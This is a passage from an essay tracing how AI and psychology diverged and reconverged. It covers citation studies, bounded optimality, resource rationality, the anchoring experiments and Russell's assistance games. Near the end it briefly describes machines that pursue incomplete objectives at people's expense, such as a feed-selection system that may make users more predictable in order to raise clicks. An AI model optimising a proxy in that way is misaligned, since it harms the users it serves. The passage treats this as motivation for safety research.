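The references in *Cognitive Science* also changed. Leydesdorff and Goldstone (2012), in *Interdisciplinarity at the Journal and Specialty Level*, analysed 904 documents that the journal published between 1980 and 2011. They describe an interdisciplinary space that authors built in the 1980s and developed in the 1990s, followed by a return to cognitive psychology in the 2000s. They also mapped the journals that authors in *Cognitive Science* and in *Artificial Intelligence* cited most in 2011. Only one journal, the general-interest *Science*, appeared on both maps.

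That map leaves out any journal that received less than 1% of the citations, so it misses weaker links. In an earlier count, *The Import and Export of Cognitive Science*, Goldstone and Leydesdorff (2006) found that articles in computer science and AI journals cited *Cognitive Science* 429 times in 2004, more than articles in any other group of journals. In 1988 the figure for AI journals had been 111. By this measure, AI researchers paid more attention to cognitive scientists than they got in return, since only 75 of the 1,090 citations in *Cognitive Science* were to AI journals.

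A similar imbalance exists in explainable AI, where researchers try to make a system's decisions understandable to people. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) shows that computer scientists working on this problem cite psychologists working on it more often than the psychologists cite them. These examples cover small parts of AI, and journals are a poor sample of the field because much of its research appears at conferences. Still, they are evidence against the idea that AI researchers stopped reading psychology.

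### The textbook came too late

Russell and Norvig published the first edition of their textbook in 1995. If AI's citations of psychology fell from the mid-1960s to a low around 1990, the textbook can't have caused the fall.

AI also had a literature of its own by then. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff (1996), in *Mapping change in scientific specialties*, used citations between journals from 1982 to 1992 to work out when AI became a distinct discipline. They concluded that AI's journals formed a discipline only from 1988. Before that, the group of journals around *Artificial Intelligence* changed almost completely from one year to the next. Psychology and cognitive science journals fell inside the group in 1982 and 1988, and in most other years they formed separate groups nearby.

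The idea behind the definition is older than the book. McCarthy was designing programs without regard to human thought in 1958, and Newell stated his principle of rationality in 1980. Someone who blames the definition can cite this earlier work to make the dates fit better. But the supposed cause is then a general preference for judging programs by their results, which some researchers held decades before the field agreed on any definition. It is also hard to say whether that preference drove researchers away from psychology or grew because other methods were working.

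The definition doesn't require anyone to ignore psychology either. Newell went on to spend the 1980s on a unified theory of human cognition. Poole and Mackworth, whose textbook is also about agents, write in *A Brief History of Artificial Intelligence* that one could describe the science of AI as "synthetic psychology". Researchers who accept the definition can leave psychology out, but whether they do must depend on other things.

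### Other explanations

Money is one possible cause of the separation. The stable set of AI journals that van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff found after 1988 included journals on expert systems, the field's main commercial product of that decade. A company that sells a diagnostic program cares whether the diagnosis is right, not whether the program reached it as a doctor would. Gentner notes that companies now employ many AI researchers, whose projects don't require them to ask what cognition is. *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Morgan Frank's own account of the 2019 citation study, reports that industrial institutions have been overtaking universities as the hubs of AI research. Commercial incentives may help keep the fields apart today, but they can't explain the early decline, because citations of psychology had been falling for about fifteen years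 before expert systems became a business.

The shift to statistics and large collections of data is a better-supported explanation, at least for language. Wahle and colleagues note that researchers with backgrounds in electrical engineering drove a marked growth in statistical methods for speech in the 1980s. People who design programs that learn from millions of words need mathematics more than they did before, and linguists' rules less. This fits the change in NLP citations after 2000. Among citations to fields outside computer science, linguistics lost more than half its share, while mathematics gained. The rational-agent definition gives researchers a reason to disregard how people think, so if it had caused the change, psychology should have lost at least as much as linguistics, but psychology's share rose.

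Psychology also contributed to the separation. Gentner asks reviewers for *Cognitive Science* and its conference to stop insisting that every paper include an experiment with human subjects. An AI researcher with a good simulation and no laboratory would have struggled to publish there. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes psychology more harshly, for a history of weak theoretical foundations and "a neglect for computational and formal skills". Psychologists also turned towards neuroscience in the 2000s. Leydesdorff and Goldstone think this shift, along with university rankings that made interdisciplinary work riskier, helped draw cognitive science back into psychology departments.

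The fields may also have separated without anyone wanting them to. Leydesdorff and Goldstone compare cognitive science with a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Schelling's simulated residents are fairly tolerant and move only if, say, fewer than 30% of their neighbours belong to their own group, but the neighbourhoods soon become sharply divided. Researchers can read only so much, and as a field grows they can fill their reading time with work by close colleagues. The share of citations in NLP papers that went to other NLP papers rose from one in 20 in 1980 to two in five in 2020, but this only brought NLP level with the average for the 23 fields by 2022. Growth probably doesn't fully explain the change, because other fields also grew and their citations became slightly more diverse.

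Better evidence could separate these explanations. If commercial aims matter most, company researchers should cite psychology less than university researchers working on the same topic in the same year. If statistics matters most, citations of psychology should have dropped in speech, vision and language in the order those areas adopted statistical methods. To test the definition's effect, someone could compare departments that adopted Russell and Norvig's textbook in different years and check whether their students then cited less psychology than earlier students had. Neither Frank and colleagues nor Wahle and colleagues made these comparisons. On current evidence, the definition probably described a separation already well under way rather than causing it, although teaching the definition to new students may have helped make the separation permanent.

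### Was the separation good for both fields?

Russell and Norvig write in their textbook that early authors often confused how well a program did a task with how well it modeled the way people do the task. An author would argue that a program was a good model because it performed well, or the other way round. Later authors kept the two claims apart, which Russell and Norvig think allowed both AI and cognitive science to develop more rapidly.

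There is a strong case for separating artificial intelligence from psychology, because a model of human thought and a useful machine have to meet requirements that often conflict. For example, people are slow to store new symbols in long-term memory. A psychologist's program should be just as slow, but an engineer would be foolish to build in the delay. When one program had to serve both purposes, any change that improved it for one risked making it worse for the other. Similarly, MYCIN's certainty factors seemed to match how doctors reason, but probability theory turned out to be the better tool.

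Psychologists also benefited. Once they stopped treating success at a task as evidence about the mind, they had to test their models against data that could distinguish one mental process from another, such as how long people take and which mistakes they make.

This is a good argument for separating the claims but not the fields, since an author can state clearly whether a program is meant as a theory or a tool and still read the other field's journals. Russell and Norvig don't suggest otherwise, and they add that AI and cognitive science continue to fertilise each other, especially in computer vision. Both fields have made progress since the 1960s, but nobody can observe whether they moved "more rapidly" than they would have if they had stayed closer. Gentner's history suggests that closer ties helped psychology. She credits contact with the other cognitive sciences for making it acceptable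 for psychologists to propose theories of internal mental structures and build intricate computational models of them.

The people who think the separation did harm haven't measured it either. Wahle and colleagues call NLP's lack of engagement with other research "an indictment" of the field and point to language systems that have hurt people because their developers gave them too little thought. That may be right, but they don't show that developers who cited more psychology or social science built better systems. One of their own results is awkward for them. Among NLP papers from before 2000, the most cited ones generally drew on a wider range of fields. Among papers from the 2010s, the most cited ones drew on a narrower range. If other researchers' citations are any guide to usefulness, breadth had stopped paying off within the field. (Wahle and colleagues find this alarming, since young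 researchers take such papers as models of how to write.)

Bibel describes a different loss in *On a Scientific Discipline (Once) Named AI*. He argues that AI's founders intended a fundamental science comparable to physics or biology, and that its subject matter is now scattered over at least half a dozen disciplines. That would hurt anyone who wants to understand intelligence, even if the machines worked just as well.

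An exchange in the comments on the 2024 blog post comes closest to the real disagreement. A reader compared AI with aeroplanes, much as Russell and Norvig do, and suggested that it may be so unlike human thought that psychology papers are irrelevant. The reply was that AI researchers constantly make claims about people, such as predicting that machines will overtake them, and may not know what they are talking about. Both points can be true, because the aeroplane comparison is a defence of the engineering, but a researcher who says that a machine reasons better than people do is also making a claim about people and needs evidence about them.

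### Neural networks and reinforcement learning

Two of the most important methods in modern AI came largely from people who studied minds and brains. Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who introduced the perceptron in 1958, presented this early neural network as a model of how the brain stores information. It consisted of simple units with adjustable connections, and it learned by changing the connections whenever it gave a wrong answer. In 1986 another psychologist, David Rumelhart, together with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, popularised a way to train networks with several layers. The method, backpropagation, has four steps:

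1. Give the network an example and compare its output with the right answer.
2. Work backwards through the layers to calculate how much each connection contributed to the error.
3. Change each connection slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
4. Repeat with more examples.

Rumelhart and his colleague James McClelland wanted a theory of the mind. They trained a network to produce the past tenses of English verbs and argued that children might learn them in a similar way, without storing explicit rules. Critics such as Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the whole approach, and Gentner recalls "scathing dismissals" from both sides. *Cognitive Science* published work on neural networks despite the dispute. Neuroscientists also took an interest. *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience* (2025) links a late-1980s peak in the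 spread of AI-related papers through neuroscience to the rise of backpropagation.

At the time, little of this counted as AI. Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff found that between 1982 and 1992 neural network research belonged neither to AI nor to the journals with direct citation links to it. While the AI journals were forming a separate discipline, psychologists and their collaborators were developing the method behind today's language models outside it. A history of AI based only on AI journals will miss psychology's contribution.

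Citation counts can also miss psychology's influence because an engineer who trains a network today uses an idea that psychologists helped to develop, but has no need to cite them. Wahle and colleagues suggest that NLP researchers may likewise cite papers that drew on other fields rather than the original work. The 2.6% share of citations therefore probably understates psychology's influence on AI, although much of that influence is old.

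Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns by trial and error from rewards, began with animals. Around 1900 the psychologist Edward Thorndike put cats in boxes that they could open by pressing a lever or pulling a loop. He concluded that animals tend to repeat actions that lead to satisfaction. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn from surprise, so a reward that an animal fully expects teaches it nothing new. Richard Sutton, who had studied psychology as an undergraduate, and Andrew Barto extended this idea in the 1980s to learning from moment to moment. Their learner keeps an estimate, V, of the reward still to come, and corrects it with a prediction error:

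Prediction error = reward received + V(next moment) − V(this moment)

(The full version counts later rewards for slightly less.) Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows it. At first the animal expects nothing, so the juice produces an error of +1. After training, the light produces that error instead, because it raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, and the juice produces none. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1.

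| | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | +1 |
| After training, juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| After training, no juice | +1 | −1 |

Wolfram Schultz had found much the same pattern while recording from monkey neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The neurons fired in response to unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal predicted juice, they fired at the signal instead, and their activity dipped if the juice didn't come. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague proposed that these neurons broadcast a prediction error like the one in Sutton and Barto's equation. This became the leading account of dopamine's role in learning, though later experiments have complicated it. Researchers had turned a theory from the study of animals into an engineering method, which was then used to explain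 the brain.

The exchange between AI and neuroscience has continued. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) compares the disciplines that neuroscientists cite in AI-related papers with those they cite in other papers, and finds that the two sets have grown steadily more alike. AI researchers have been more selective with psychology, taking its account of how animals learn to get what they want but much less of its research on how people fail to. *Bridging Minds and Machines* (2025) notes that robotics researchers have often drawn on behavioural science through reinforcement learning, but that AI models often assume optimised behaviour and overlook people's irrationality and emotional complexity.

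## Can a standard of rationality also explain how people think?

In the 1950s, some psychologists began to treat expected utility theory, along with logic and probability theory, as a hypothesis about how people actually think. On this view, as Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum (2015) recount in *Computational rationality*, people are "intuitive statisticians" who weigh chances and outcomes roughly as expected utility theory requires. The hypothesis did badly in experiments, but it later returned with a modification that came from AI.

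### Simon's bounded rationality

Herbert Simon, an economist who also built GPS with Newell, was an early critic of the idea that people maximise expected utility. To do that, a person would have to list every option and every outcome, with a probability and a utility for each outcome, and nobody does this when buying a house. In 1955 Simon proposed replacing this "economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that suits the information people have and "the computational capacities that are actually possessed by organisms" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*). Two years later he named the idea bounded rationality.

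Herbert Simon's best-known proposal was satisficing. A person who satisfices decides what would be good enough, looks at the options one at a time, and takes the first that qualifies. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives the example of someone who can choose one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. Every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the remaining five. One of those might have been better, but checking would have taken time and effort.

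Simon thought a sensible rule has to fit both the limits of the mind and the environment in which people use it. But he didn't say how to find such rules in general, as Russell and Subramanian later complained in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They agreed that satisficing describes many real decision-makers. For certain problems, researchers could even calculate the threshold for "good enough", but they had to take the rest of the procedure as given.

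### Heuristics and biases

In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran the experiments that most undermined the original hypothesis. In one, they rigged a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 to stop at either 10 or 65, and spun it in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

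A number from a wheel of fortune contains no information about the United Nations, so by the rules of probability it should not have affected people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number they are shown, the anchor, and adjust it using what they know, but stop too soon. They called this "anchoring and adjustment". It is a heuristic, a quick rule that usually gives a tolerable answer and sometimes a bad one. A bias is the error that a heuristic repeatedly produces.

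Researchers have since reported dozens of biases. For example, people neglect how common something is in general when they judge a particular case, and they overestimate how often extreme events happen. These biases were a serious problem for anyone who wanted to predict behaviour with expected utility or probability theory, and they left psychologists without a good replacement for these theories. Lieder and Griffiths point out that there are now so many proposed heuristics that it is often hard to predict which one a person will use in a new situation.

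### Two defences of human judgement

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the trouble was partly with the standard. A heuristic that breaks the rules of probability may still work very well in the places where people use it. One of his examples, "take the best", is a rule for guessing which of two cities is larger:

1. Take the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is the national capital.
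2. If only one of the two cities has it, choose that city and stop.
3. Otherwise go on to the next most reliable clue.

The rule never weighs clues against one another. In 1996 Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested it in a computer simulation with German cities, and it was at least as accurate as statistical methods that combined all the clues. It works because a few clues carry most of the information about a city's size. It would do worse where many weak clues matter equally.

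This reply also partly answers the wheel of fortune experiment. In ordinary conversation, someone who mentions a number just before asking a question is usually giving a hint. Participants who treat the number as a hint are mistaken in the laboratory, but the habit serves them well elsewhere. This explanation is less plausible, however, when the number comes from a spinning wheel.

John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, went further in 1990. Gigerenzer looked for good rules one at a time, whereas Anderson wanted to derive people's behaviour from the problem they face. He called his method rational analysis, and it has six steps:

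1. State precisely what the mind is trying to achieve.
2. Build a formal model of the environment to which it has adapted.
3. Assume as little as possible about its computing limits.
4. Work out the best behaviour, given the goal, the environment and the limits.
5. Compare this with what people do in experiments.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the assumptions and repeat.

Memory was Anderson's most successful case. He supposed that the task of memory is to have ready the information someone is most likely to need next, so forgetting need not be a defect. He and Lael Schooler then looked at how often information recurs in the world, using sources such as newspaper headlines. A word that had appeared often or recently was more likely to appear again, and its chances of reappearing fell over time along much the same curve as human forgetting. Lieder and Griffiths report that a model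 built on this idea correctly predicted how frequency, recency and the spacing of practice affect the speed and accuracy of recall.

This is the rational-agent definition applied to psychology. Anderson derived the behaviour from a goal and an environment without first asking about mechanisms, much as Newell's knowledge level allows. The third step is the weak point, because if people's limits are large, an analysis that leaves most of them out can't explain the mistakes those limits cause. The best answer to a realistic problem is also often too hard for any brain to compute.

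### Four candidates for a definition of intelligence

AI researchers had run into the same difficulty with machines. Russell and Subramanian considered four properties the field might aim for and argued that only one was achievable and worth achieving.

Perfect rationality, the standard used in the vacuum-cleaner world, requires an agent to always take the action with the highest expected utility. Outside trivial environments, no program can meet this standard, because working out the best action takes time and the world changes before the calculation is finished.

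A machine with calculative rationality eventually produces the action that would have been best when it started thinking. Programs can meet this standard, and Russell and Subramanian say that most theoretical work in AI had aimed at it. But the standard has little practical value. A calculatively rational chess program finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

The obvious fix is metalevel rationality, in which the machine decides how much to think by choosing the best combination of calculations and action for each decision. A chess program would examine exactly the lines of play that are worth the time. However, choosing which calculations to do is itself a calculation, often a harder one than the original problem. Rough versions, such as rules that limit how far ahead a program looks, help in practice, but the full version is almost as unattainable as perfect rationality.

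Bounded optimality, their preferred candidate, applies the standard to the program and not to each action or each train of thought:

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

Here M is the machine and E is the set of environments it may face. V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of running program l on M in E, including any harm caused by the program being too slow. "Argmax" means the program with the highest value of V. If the machine is a personal computer with eight megabytes of memory, there are 2 to the power of 67 million possible programs, most of which can't play legal chess. At least one of them must have the best expected results in chess tournaments on that computer. Some program always meets the standard, because the standard is to be the best of the programs that the machine can run.

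In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell explains that a machine can do only so much computation "before the world changes", and that the bounded-optimal program is the best one the machine can run within that limit. That program may be a simple rule, if no cleverer one would do better on that machine.

Under this definition, the designer still has to find the best program. Russell and Subramanian proved that they could find it, but only for simple cases, such as a machine that reads postcodes and has to route each letter before the next one arrives. They claimed more tentatively that the whole field could be understood as the study of bounded optimality, a claim that in their words "may, or may not, stand the test of time".

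### An example with two methods

Suppose a machine has to answer questions and can use either of two methods. Method A is right 95% of the time and takes 10 seconds. Method B is right 80% of the time and takes 1 second. A right answer earns 100 points, and every second taken subtracts a fixed number of points.

| | Expected points before time cost | Time | Score at 1 point per second | Score at 3 points per second |
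|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 95 | 10 seconds | 85 | 65 |
| Method B | 80 | 1 second | 79 | 77 |

If each second takes 1 point off the score, the best program uses A. If each second takes off 3 points, it uses B and gets one answer in five wrong. The two score equally at a penalty of about 1.67 points per second, where the 15 extra points that A earns equal the penalty for its nine extra seconds. A calculatively rational machine would use A whatever the penalty, because A's answers are better.

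Russell and Subramanian proved that when each second of delay lowers an answer's value by a fixed amount, a machine built from methods like these should run only the method with the highest quality after subtracting the loss from delay. Running B before A would waste a second. With a known deadline, the machine should run the best method that finishes in time, which is B if the deadline is 5 seconds away and A if it is 12 seconds away.

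The answer changes again if the deadline is unpredictable. Suppose it is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 20 seconds, there is no other penalty for taking time, and the machine gives its best answer so far when the deadline arrives. Running only A scores 47.5 on average, because half the time it has no answer ready. Running only B scores 76. Running B and then A scores 82.75, because the machine has a rough answer after one second and a better one after eleven. The best design under these conditions therefore makes a quick first guess and improves it with further thought, which looks rather like the way people think.

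### The idea moves into psychology

Psychologists could apply this definition to people by treating the brain as the machine. Falk Lieder is explicit about where he found it. In a summary of his doctoral research, Lieder (2020) writes that he drew on Russell and Subramanian's work to turn the idea of making the best use of limited mental resources into a precise theory. He and Thomas Griffiths, a psychologist and computer scientist at Princeton, call the theory resource rationality. For a single decision, they define the best heuristic as the one with the highest value of:

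expected utility of the result − expected cost of the time and mental effort

This is the calculation in the table, with the methods replaced by heuristics that a brain can carry out. Lieder and Griffiths think evolution, childhood development and practice have mostly done the calculation already, so people can apply the resulting rule without working it out themselves. Their method, resource-rational analysis, starts like Anderson's, with a problem and its ideal solution. They then add assumptions about which mental operations people can use and how much time and effort each one takes, and use these to derive a step-by-step process. That process predicts response times and errors as well as final choices.

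Gershman, Horvitz and Tenenbaum had made a similar proposal for brains, minds and machines together, which they called computational rationality. One of their examples is a program for emergency medicine that grew out of Horvitz's work on normative expert systems. While it reasons about a patient with breathing trouble, it keeps estimating whether more computation is worth the delay. It recommends treatment when the expected value of further computation falls to zero.

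They also argue that people and machines use some of the same shortcuts. Google's self-driving car kept track of its surroundings with a particle filter, a program that maintains a limited set of guesses about where things are and drops the unlikely ones as evidence arrives. Similar models describe how people follow several moving dots at once and how they read. Take the sentence "The woman brought the sandwich from the kitchen tripped." Most readers assume that the woman brought the sandwich, and are lost when they reach "tripped". The sentence actually means that somebody brought her the sandwich and she tripped. A program that keeps only 20 guesses about the grammar often makes the same mistake, because it drops the correct reading before reaching the last word.

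A puzzle about repeated choices has a similar explanation. Suppose one button pays off 70% of the time and another 30%. Always pressing the first would win 70% of rounds, but people and other animals often press the first about 70% of the time and the second about 30%, which wins only 58%. Lieder and Griffiths describe an analysis by Edward Vul and colleagues, who assumed that people imagine possible outcomes before each choice and asked how many they should imagine. If acting takes at most three times as long as imagining an outcome, imagining just one is best, and choosing on that basis produces the 70/30 split. Imagining more outcomes becomes worthwhile as the stakes rise, and people do move towards always pressing the better button when researchers offer more money.

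The theory has also sometimes led to a heuristic that nobody had described before. Lieder and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the best strategy under given costs, and applied it to a choice between bets whose payoffs are hidden until someone clicks on them. The program found that when the stakes are low and one outcome is very likely, a person should look only at what each bet pays in that outcome and take the first that pays enough. This rule combines satisficing with "take the best". A follow-up experiment found that people use the rule for the kind of problem it suits.

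In a 2020 paper, *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths argues more broadly that three limits give human intelligence its character. People have one lifetime to learn in, one brain to compute with, and slow channels such as speech for passing on what they know. He connects these limits to people's ability to learn from few examples, break problems into parts, and build up a culture over generations. Machines don't share the limits in the same form. A company can train a program on more games than anyone could play in many lifetimes, add more processors, and copy the result exactly. If Griffiths is right, there is no reason to expect a machine to think as people do just because both are doing their best, since the best program depends on the limits of whatever runs it.

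### An experiment about buses

Anchoring is a good test for resource rationality because it looked like a clear case of irrationality. The resource-rational explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust their guess in small steps, each of which takes time. Stopping early leaves the estimate too close to the anchor, but may be the best choice if the remaining error matters less than the time. If so, people should adjust less when their time is valuable and more when accuracy is important.

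Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman (2018) tested this in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*. They recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. The others saw when a commuter had reached a bus stop, along with the timetable and ten examples of earlier departures, and predicted when he would get on a bus. They could earn up to 100 points for each prediction. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, so an answer after three and a half seconds earned nothing. In some rounds they lost 10 points for every unit of error. Each person did rounds with both penalties, with each penalty alone, and with neither.

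The researchers inferred an anchor from the pattern of errors rather than providing one. The errors suggested that people started from a delay of about 7.5 minutes and moved towards the true value. The table shows what share of that distance they covered.

| | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost points |
|---|---|---|
| Time costs nothing | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Time costs points | 19.6% | 42.5% |

On average, charging for time cut the adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and charging for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%. For example, if the bus was really 27.5 minutes late, charging for time would move the typical prediction from about 17.6 minutes to 13.7. Both effects were in the predicted direction and too large to attribute to chance. A second experiment, in which the researchers supplied the anchors, also found both effects.

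The experiment shows that people respond to what time and errors cost them, but not that they balance the two optimally. The true departure times were partly random, so even a perfect forecaster could not have matched them and would also have underestimated the extreme delays. The percentages in the table therefore exaggerate how biased people were, though this doesn't explain why the figures changed with the incentives. It is also unsurprising that people paid attention to a clock that was costing them money. The evidence has become less favourable to the more distinctive claim, that people adjust step by step from an anchor.

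In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (December 2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested whether people stay closer to an anchor when they have less time. Their four studies with 898 participants did not confirm this. In two of the studies, people used a visual scale or chose between two answers so that they could respond faster, and the anchoring effect disappeared. Röseler (2024) had already reported three replications with 657 participants, in which anchoring was robust but did not depend on whether people had to do a second mental task at the same time. If adjustment takes effort, the second task should have interfered with it.

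Röseler and colleagues want to discard the current version of the adjustment model, although they still think some model of this type is the most promising. The best-known bias, the anchoring effect in the wheel of fortune experiment, still has no settled explanation. But the general idea of resource rationality doesn't depend on the adjustment model. In *Time pressure changes how people explore and respond to uncertainty* (2022), 99 people chose between options with uncertain rewards. Under time pressure, they repeated earlier choices more often and paid less attention to uncertainty. Exploring uncertain options also took them longer, so it makes sense to do less of it in a hurry.

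### Can any behaviour count as optimal?

A critic might say that no behavior could disprove the theory. In the example with two methods, picking the fast method B is optimal if a second is worth more than 1.67 points to the person, and picking the slow method A is optimal if it is worth less. If a researcher may choose the value of time after seeing which method the person picked, either choice confirms the theory.

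In a commentary printed with Lieder and Griffiths's article, Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs objected that the assumed limit changes with the subject. It is time in studies of decisions, storage in studies of memory, and the number of variables in studies of reasoning. They warned that with so much freedom, researchers risk "just-so" stories that fit the data after the fact. They would prefer a single limit on how much information the mind can carry. Two other commentators, Wei Ji Ma and Michael Woodford, added that nobody has a principled way to choose the limits.

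Lieder and Griffiths reply that mental limits are real properties of brains, so researchers can measure them separately, for example by testing how quickly someone performs a basic operation or how many items she can hold in memory. Where researchers have to estimate a limit from the behaviour itself, they should judge the model by whether it predicts something else. In the example, if someone prefers B to A, her time must be worth more than 1.67 points per second. If she is then offered a method that is right 85% of the time and takes 5 seconds, she should refuse it, because it beats B only if a second is worth less than 1.25 points. If she accepts and the value of her time hasn't changed, the model is wrong.

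Lieder and Griffiths reject the proposal for a single limit because, they argue, a shortage of time is different from a shortage of memory. That seems right, but it leaves researchers a lot of freedom. By their own count, older rational models let a researcher vary people's prior beliefs, the data they have seen and what they value. The new models add the mental resources available and the penalty for using each one.

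The theory is sometimes wrong in practice. In experiments where people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, researchers can calculate how long a person should watch to earn points at the fastest rate, and people watch for longer than that. Measuring how close people come to the ideal is more useful than labeling them rational or irrational. For example, Lieder and Griffiths describe a study of planning in which people achieved about 86% of the best possible balance between good decisions and time, and agreed with the ideal strategy about 55% of the time.

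Their argument that people can hold poor beliefs about astronomy or philosophy and still be resource-rational is less convincing. They say such beliefs rarely affect decisions that matter, so improving them would waste effort. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because good judgement counts in its favour while bad judgement on an unimportant subject doesn't count against it. They admit that uncertainty about people's limits can make these models hard to refute. At worst, they say, resource rationality could be a template for explanations that are only slightly less unrealistic than the old ones.

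The objection therefore holds for any study that chooses the costs to fit the behaviour and does nothing further, but not for studies that fix the costs in advance, as the bus experiment did by setting a points penalty for each second. Even that experiment could not measure how much effort each adjustment took, and later studies have cast doubt on that part of the explanation.

### A common language

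Lieder and Griffiths say that bounded optimality provides a common language for computer science, psychology and neuroscience. Gershman and colleagues describe fields that developed together, mostly diverged, and are now converging again. They are partly right. A psychologist who studies reading and an engineer who works on driverless cars can both describe their problem as keeping track of many possibilities with limited memory, and can use the same algorithm. Researchers have extended the approach to moral decisions, in a proposal called resource-rational contractualism.

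So far, though, bounded optimality has done more for psychology than for AI. It began as a specification for machines, and psychologists adopted it about two decades later. Lieder and Griffiths's main examples of ideas that moved from psychology to AI are reinforcement learning and neural networks, which are much older than resource rationality. They mostly describe resource rationality's own benefits for AI as still to come. Gershman and colleagues admitted in 2015 that a genuine unifying theory was still mostly a promise, and the dispute over anchoring ten years later suggests that there still isn't one.

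The rational-agent definition probably divided the fields most when researchers took it in its ideal form. Engineers could then specify good behaviour without reference to people, while psychologists collected evidence that people didn't meet the specification. Once the definition includes the limits of the machine, a person and a computer become two cases of the same problem. But an engineer starts with a known machine and objective and looks for a good program, while a psychologist has to infer the objective, the limits and the program from behaviour alone. Most engineers can therefore use the shared definition without reading any psychology. The exception is engineers whose machines have to infer what people want from what they do, since psychologists work on the same problem.

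## Why would a machine built to serve people need psychology?

Stuart Russell thinks this exception will have to become the rule. He believes a capable machine can act safely on people's behalf only if it keeps working out what they want, which requires an account of how they think.

His argument starts from the standard model, which works only if the machine's fixed objective is complete and correct. In chess it is, because the rules define winning and the program can only move pieces. Outside games, people rarely manage to state everything they care about. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. A more capable machine will find more ways to sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out.

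One of Russell's present-day examples, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is the software that selects posts on social media. If its objective is clicks, it may do better by making users more predictable than by showing them what they like. (His source for this is a magazine article that he co-wrote, so the example shows what the objective permits better than what the software has done.)

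### Their objectives or ours

Russell traces the mistake to the definition of the field. It is reasonable to call people intelligent when their actions achieve their own objectives, because people, unlike machines, are entitled to pursue their own objectives. In his lecture slides *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell compares two definitions. Under the old one, a machine is intelligent if we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives. Under the new one, it is beneficial if we can expect them to achieve ours. He wants the new definition to define the whole field: "It isn't 'AI safety,' it's AI".

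The change looks small, but our objectives are in us, so a designer can't simply copy them into the machine. Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* therefore proposes three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

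An earlier version, from 2017, used "values" instead of "preferences". Russell changed the word because readers thought he wanted to install a moral code. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes a passage from the book in which Russell says he means how much someone wants anything "from pizza to paradise".

The second principle makes no difference if the machine will never learn more, because it can then optimise the average of the objectives it considers possible. If it expects more evidence, it may gain by asking or waiting, just as checking the forecast can help someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

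A machine that is uncertain about what people want can still act. In an example from Russell's slides, someone asks a robot to fetch coffee. The request is evidence that she values coffee more than the robot had assumed. The robot learns nothing about how much she values the vase on the table, but it doesn't need to know if it leaves the vase alone. Leaving things alone is usually safe, since people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves.

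### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned these ideas into a formal game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot play it, and both see the state of the world and each other's actions. Only the human knows the reward function, the rule that assigns a number to what happens. The robot starts with a probability for each reward function the human might have. Both players receive the same payoff, which the human's reward function determines.

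The assistance game grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward function by watching what she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two flaws in using this method alone. A robot that watches people in the morning and adopts their reward function will try to get coffee for itself. And someone making coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, because she won't stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is. In an assistance game, she has a reason to teach, because she benefits if the robot learns what she wants.

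In an example from Russell's slides, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. The robot has only the information that the two values add up to a dollar, and it assigns equal probability to every split. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

| She makes | Value | The robot then makes | Value | Total |
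|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | $1.02 | 90 staples | $45.90 | $46.92 |
| 1 of each | $1.00 | 50 of each | $50.00 | $51.00 |

If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. The robot can then tell that she prefers staples, but not that her preference is slight. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up two cents but shows that she is nearly indifferent, and gains about four dollars. This works even if the robot assumes that she is ignoring it, because it then interprets her choice as a sign that she values the two items equally.

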